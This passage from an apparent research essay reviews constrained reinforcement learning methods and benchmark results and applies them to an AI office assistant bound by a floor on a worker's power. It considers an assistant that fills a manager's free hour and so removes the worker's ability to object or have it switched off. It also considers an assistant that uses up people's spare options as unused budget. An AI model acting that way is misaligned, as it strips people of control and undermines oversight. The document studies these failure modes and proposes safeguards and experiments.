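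| Round | Worker's power | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 bits | 0 |
| 3 | 3.07 bits | 0 |
| 7 | 1.69 bits | 4.1 |
| 13 | 2.99 bits | 8.0 |
| 17 | 3.43 bits | 6.6 |
| 27 | 2.86 bits | 5.8 |
| Eventually | 3 bits | 6 |

The worker spends ten rounds in a row below the floor. The multiplier rises only during a shortfall and keeps rising until it ends, so the worker then overshoots 3 bits. The swings shrink, and the multiplier settles at the shadow price of 6 points per bit. Reaching that value takes shortfalls that exceed surpluses by 6 bits in total. Starting with a high multiplier doesn't prevent a shortfall. A multiplier of 12 holds the worker at 6 bits at first, but each round of surplus lowers it, and by round 10 the worker is down to 2 bits.

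Researchers gained a common set of tasks for studying this behavior in 2019, when Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, in which simulated robots move around hazards. A year later, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the swings to the multiplier's reliance on accumulated error, which control engineers call integral control. They added two terms from the standard industrial controller, known as PID:

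λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (accumulated excess) + K_D × (rate of change of the excess)

The proportional term, with weight K_P, reacts to a breach at once. The derivative term, with weight K_D, reacts to quickly rising cost, so it can act before the limit is reached. In the office, a proportional term of 5 points per missing bit stops the first fall at 2.29 bits, and the worker's power then climbs back to 3 bits without passing it. The method set a record on Safety Gym at the time.

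Small changes to such a controller can alter where the agent settles. According to *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022), the accumulated term grows very fast when the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe. The paper proposes replacing it with a weighted average that gives old breaches less and less weight. But if the formula is applied to the office as written, the multiplier can stay above zero only while the worker is below the minimum. With weights that add up to 10 points per missing bit, the worker settles at 2.5 bits.

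### Where trained robots end up

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safety methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained every agent for 500 million steps with ten random seeds and a cost limit of 25 per run. The table gives final costs on the easiest level of four of the tasks. It includes an agent with no limit and one penalized for cost at a fixed rate.

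| Method | Reaching goals | Pushing a block | Humanoid running | Walking with two of six feet raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100.4 | 227.7 | 1,153.0 | 59.5 |
| Fixed price | 10.2 | 150.8 | 1.0 | 23.0 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 24.9 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| PID multiplier | 24.9 | 19.9 | 14.3 | 12.4 |
| Growing penalty (P3O) | 25.2 | 26.7 | 19.3 | 12.1 |
| Small policy steps (FOCOPS) | 25.1 | 24.4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
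| Switching between reward and cost (CRPO) | 24.8 | 25.0 | 29.0 | 6.7 |
| Remaining budget as an input (PPOSauté) | 94.0 | 244.3 | 480.5 | 49.8 |

On the goal-reaching task, five methods end between 24.8 and 25.2, as the theorem predicts. The same fixed penalty, however, leaves the agent far inside the limit on one task and at six times the limit on another, because the benefit of breaking the limit differs between tasks.

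The full results are more mixed. In 21 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, the agent with no limit went over 25, so the limit probably constrains the other agents there. Five methods produced 105 results in those settings, not counting the fixed penalty and PPOSauté, which often went far over the limit. Of these results, 47 ended within 2 units of the limit, 51 ended further below it and 7 further above. All 47 were among the 60 results from the four tasks in which a robot navigates or reaches for a target. None of the 45 results from the four walking and running tasks ended within 2 units of the limit, and 42 of them were below it.

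Many of the agents that stayed below their cost limits had not learned the task. On the hardest version of the walking task, where the robot should keep four of its six feet off the ground, all five agents earned almost no reward and had costs below 2. This kind of unused budget is likely to disappear as training improves. On the easiest version, the agent with a Lagrange multiplier earned 15.5 points while using less than half of its budget, and the agent with no limit earned only 16.8, so using the rest of the budget would have added little reward. The same would be true in an office where the worker's remaining options hardly interfere with the task.

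Starting training without a limit can also remove the surplus. Tomilin and colleagues found that agents trained with the limit from the start were too cautious on the hardest version of a task in which a robot walks between hazards. When the safety methods started from an agent trained with no limit, they made better use of the budget. But on a task with a robot arm, the same approach left all but one of the tested methods over the limit. A designer who trains an office assistant on its task first and adds the floor later might get more task reward, but at more risk to the worker.

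An agent at its limit may not have found the best plan the limit allows. On the block-pushing task, restricting how much the policy could change in each update raised the reward of three methods to about 81, from between 25 and 34, while their costs stayed close to 25. Final costs also don't show whether a method broke the limit during training. On humanoid running, three of the four methods examined did, although all four ended within it. The PID multiplier produced less excess cost than the plain multiplier on every task where either exceeded the limit.

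### Methods that stop short or overshoot

Fan and colleagues compared their own method with CRPO and a method called ESPO on a standard navigation task, SafetyPointGoal1. They recorded reward, cost and the distance between cost and the limit, which they believe no earlier study had explicitly reported. Their method earned the highest reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the other two settled well below it. They give these results only as graphs for this one task and don't claim the same ranking on others. CRPO's cost ended at 24.8 on Tomilin and colleagues' goal task, which has different hazards and a much longer training run, so CRPO doesn't always settle well below the limit.

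The new method tracks the limit closely because it pushes cost up from below even when the task doesn't need a higher cost. An ordinary multiplier can't do that because it can't fall below zero. Fan and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their method always reaches the limit, but they designed it for limits that bind. If an assistant did best by leaving the worker 4 bits, as in the earlier example of the worker who knows the clients, this method would still take the worker down to 3, and the task score would also drop by a point.

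Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, went the other way and rewarded agents for staying inside the limit. Their aim was steadier training, since other methods swing back and forth near the limit. An agent whose cost is u below the limit receives

incentive = ηα(1 − e^(−u/α))

Here η is the weight on cost, and α now sets how large the incentive can become. The incentive grows quickly at first and then levels off, much like the bounded surplus bonus described earlier. Above the limit, it turns smoothly into a penalty of η per unit of cost.

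Hazra and colleagues compared the method with eight others on three groups of simulated tasks, with a limit of 25. The method had the fewest violations overall in two groups and came close to the best in the third, where they used a small α of 0.1. In separate tests on two running robots, an α of 0.1 produced more reward but frequent violations, while 0.5 gave the best compliance at a reasonable reward, and larger values added little.

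The office example suggests why. With η at 12, twice the shadow price, the worker keeps 3.07 bits when α is 0.1, 3.30 when it is 0.5 and 3.53 when it is 1. A small incentive keeps the agent so close to the limit that ordinary variation takes it past. The same calculation contradicts one of the paper's theorems, which says that the incentive doesn't change the best policy as long as η is at least the shadow price. In the office example, that is true only when η equals the shadow price. When η is larger, the best policy lies inside the limit, which is what a designer who values surplus would want.

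Agents can also end training above their cost limit. In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot hands to play the piano. In one test, four hands played "The Great Gate of Kiev", and motor power above a set level counted as cost. They tried cost limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144 with two methods, CPO and CUP, using three seeds and 5 million steps for each limit. Both methods ended above the strictest limit. With CPO, the two stricter limits also led to lower reward and less accurate playing than the two looser ones. With CUP, relaxing the limit didn't consistently help, and the loosest limit produced the least accurate playing.

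The piano agents had a hundredth of the training that Tomilin and colleagues gave theirs, so they might have met the strictest limit with more training. The piano task was also harder. In other tests by Xu and colleagues, limits on how far the fingers could bend did not reduce reward or accuracy for two of the methods, CPO and a version of CRPO, compared with an agent that had no limit. Limits on power reduced both reward and accuracy, presumably because playing well takes power.

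Estimation error can also push agents above or below their limits. Wu and colleagues found that SAC-Lag often exceeded its limit because it underestimated cost. In Tomilin and colleagues' tests, an agent of the same type ended with a cost of 5.4 on the goal task and 0.4 on a running task, far below the limit of 25. Tangri and Calliess's agents stayed below their limit largely because their margin was so cautious.

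The evidence therefore supports the theorem's claim that the best policies are at the limit, and it suggests that capable agents tend to end up there when the task competes with the limit. It doesn't show that every trained agent will end exactly at its limit. Weak training can accidentally leave people with more control than the minimum, but it can also leave them with less, so a designer can't rely on it to protect anyone.

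### From robot costs to people's options

Trained agents are drawn towards a limit whenever a measured quantity competes with the task, so the same should happen when that quantity is human power. The things that help a robot stop in the right place apply less well to human power.

A simulator records every collision, and training can use those records to correct its mistakes. Fan and colleagues, for example, estimate expected cost with a neural network and then adjust the estimate by the costs the agent has just incurred. An office has no such record of the options a worker loses. If the assistant's model overstates the worker's power, the multiplier settles while the worker's actual power is below the permitted minimum. Training then looks complete, and further training won't reveal the error.

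Costs in these experiments also reset to zero in every run. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an agent can stay within a total budget and still take individual unsafe actions. His filter for simulated driving divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps and blocks any action whose cost exceeds this share. The filter becomes stricter in dense or changing traffic. Across four driving tasks, it reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007.

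The basic rule would work badly for people because it lets unused budget build up. Suppose a working day has ten steps and a total budget of 5, and a step uses 0 if the worker has all 6 bits and 1 if the worker has none. The filter starts by allowing 0.5 per step, which corresponds to 3 bits. If the assistant leaves the worker alone for five steps, it still has the full budget of 5 for the other five, and the filter will let it remove every choice for the rest of the day. The worker's earlier freedom doesn't make up for this, since a room that was free at ten is no use for a client meeting at four.

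Some of the assistant's actions could remove options for longer than a day, such as cancelling a lease, giving away a piece of equipment or letting a supplier go. If it can't restore those options, the swings of Lagrangian training become permanent losses. In the training run above, the worker would fall to 1.69 bits in round 7 and stay there, while the multiplier kept rising without effect. A robot that drives through a hazard zone during training gets a fresh start in the next run. Designers could allow the same resets by training the assistant on simulated workers, but the result would then depend on how well the simulation matches real ones.

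One option a person can lose is the ability to object. The worker's 64 goals might include getting a manager to overrule the assistant, or having it switched off. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives these goals no special weight, so if a manager's free hour is useful to the task, the assistant gains by filling it. By the measure, the worker has lost one goal, but they can also no longer report that the measure is wrong. A designer can guard against this by adding a separate requirement that the worker keep these options, whatever the total number of bits.

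People also change their behavior in response to the assistant. Suppose a worker can always achieve seven goals and also wants the projector, which is free on only two days out of twenty. If the worker asks every day, the success rate is 10%, and with ζ = 2 the worker has 2.81 bits of power, which is below the floor. Eventually the worker may ask only on the two days when the projector is obviously free. Every request then succeeds, so a model that learns from requests will put the success rate at 100% and the worker's power at exactly 3 bits. The office now meets the floor because the worker stopped asking on the other days. Adaptation can also work in people's favor. Colleagues might swap rooms among themselves, or resist so effectively that taking away their options no longer helps the task.

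The two settings differ most in what a surplus is worth. Like Fan and colleagues, Li and colleagues want agents to make full use of the budget, and they designed theirs to explore for reward alone while in safe regions. This makes sense when staying within the limit does no harm, as with a motor that can safely run up to a certain temperature. It makes less sense for collisions, because even a permitted collision does harm. Tomashevskiy's filtered cars had fewer collisions than the unfiltered ones but kept less distance from their surroundings on all four tasks. He takes this as a sign that the filter wasn't simply imposing wide gaps. If collisions are all that matters, the lost distance does no harm. But a person's spare options give them room to change plans, and an agent that treats those options as unused budget will use them up.

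### An experiment with a floor on human power

None of the experiments described so far trained an AI with a required minimum level of human power. Yang and colleagues' simulations of a user and a bystander came closest. Their grids would suit a direct test because they have only 25 squares, few enough to calculate what the bystander could attain.

Researchers could give the bystander sixteen possible goals, each a different square, so that the bystander's maximum power is 4 bits. For each layout, they would measure the bystander's power when the assistant does nothing and when it has been trained only to help the user. In layouts where the two figures differ widely, say 4 bits and 1 bit, they would train new assistants with a floor of 2 bits on the bystander's power. They would recalculate that power whenever the assistant's policy changed, since it depends on what the assistant will do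 later. Ten seeds per condition should be enough. Tomilin and colleagues found that the uncertainty in their scores fell from about 90% of the average with two seeds to 22% with five, and fell only slowly after that.

The experiment should vary three things:

- **The design.** One group of assistants would have a hard floor, and others would have a margin, a surplus bonus or a weaker search.
- **The accuracy of the measure.** Some assistants would see the bystander's true power, some would see it with random errors, and some would rely on a learned model of the bystander.
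- **Whether losses last.** In half of the layouts, the assistant could push boxes into places from which nobody could move them again.

The main result would be the bystander's true power at the end of training and its lowest level during training. If the argument for the boundary is right, assistants with a hard floor and an accurate measure should leave the bystander close to 2 bits, and random errors should put at least half of the bystanders below that. If bystanders usually kept 3 bits or more, researchers could look for the reason by calculating the best permitted plan exactly in the smallest layouts. If that plan also left 3 bits, the task and the bystander's options would compete less than they do in the office example, whereas a plan that left 2 bits would mean that training had stopped short.

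Simulated bystanders can't show how people adapt, so a later stage should put human players in that role. The researchers would assign each player a goal at random, whether or not the player would have chosen it, and record whether the player reached it. The success rate for each goal would then estimate how often people could have reached it if they had tried. With eight goals, measuring each rate to within 10 percentage points takes up to about 100 attempts per goal, or 800 in all. Some sessions should let players choose their own goals over several days, with a button that pauses the assistant. Comparing the two kinds of session would show whether players had stopped trying for goals they could no longer reach, and whether they could still reach the button.
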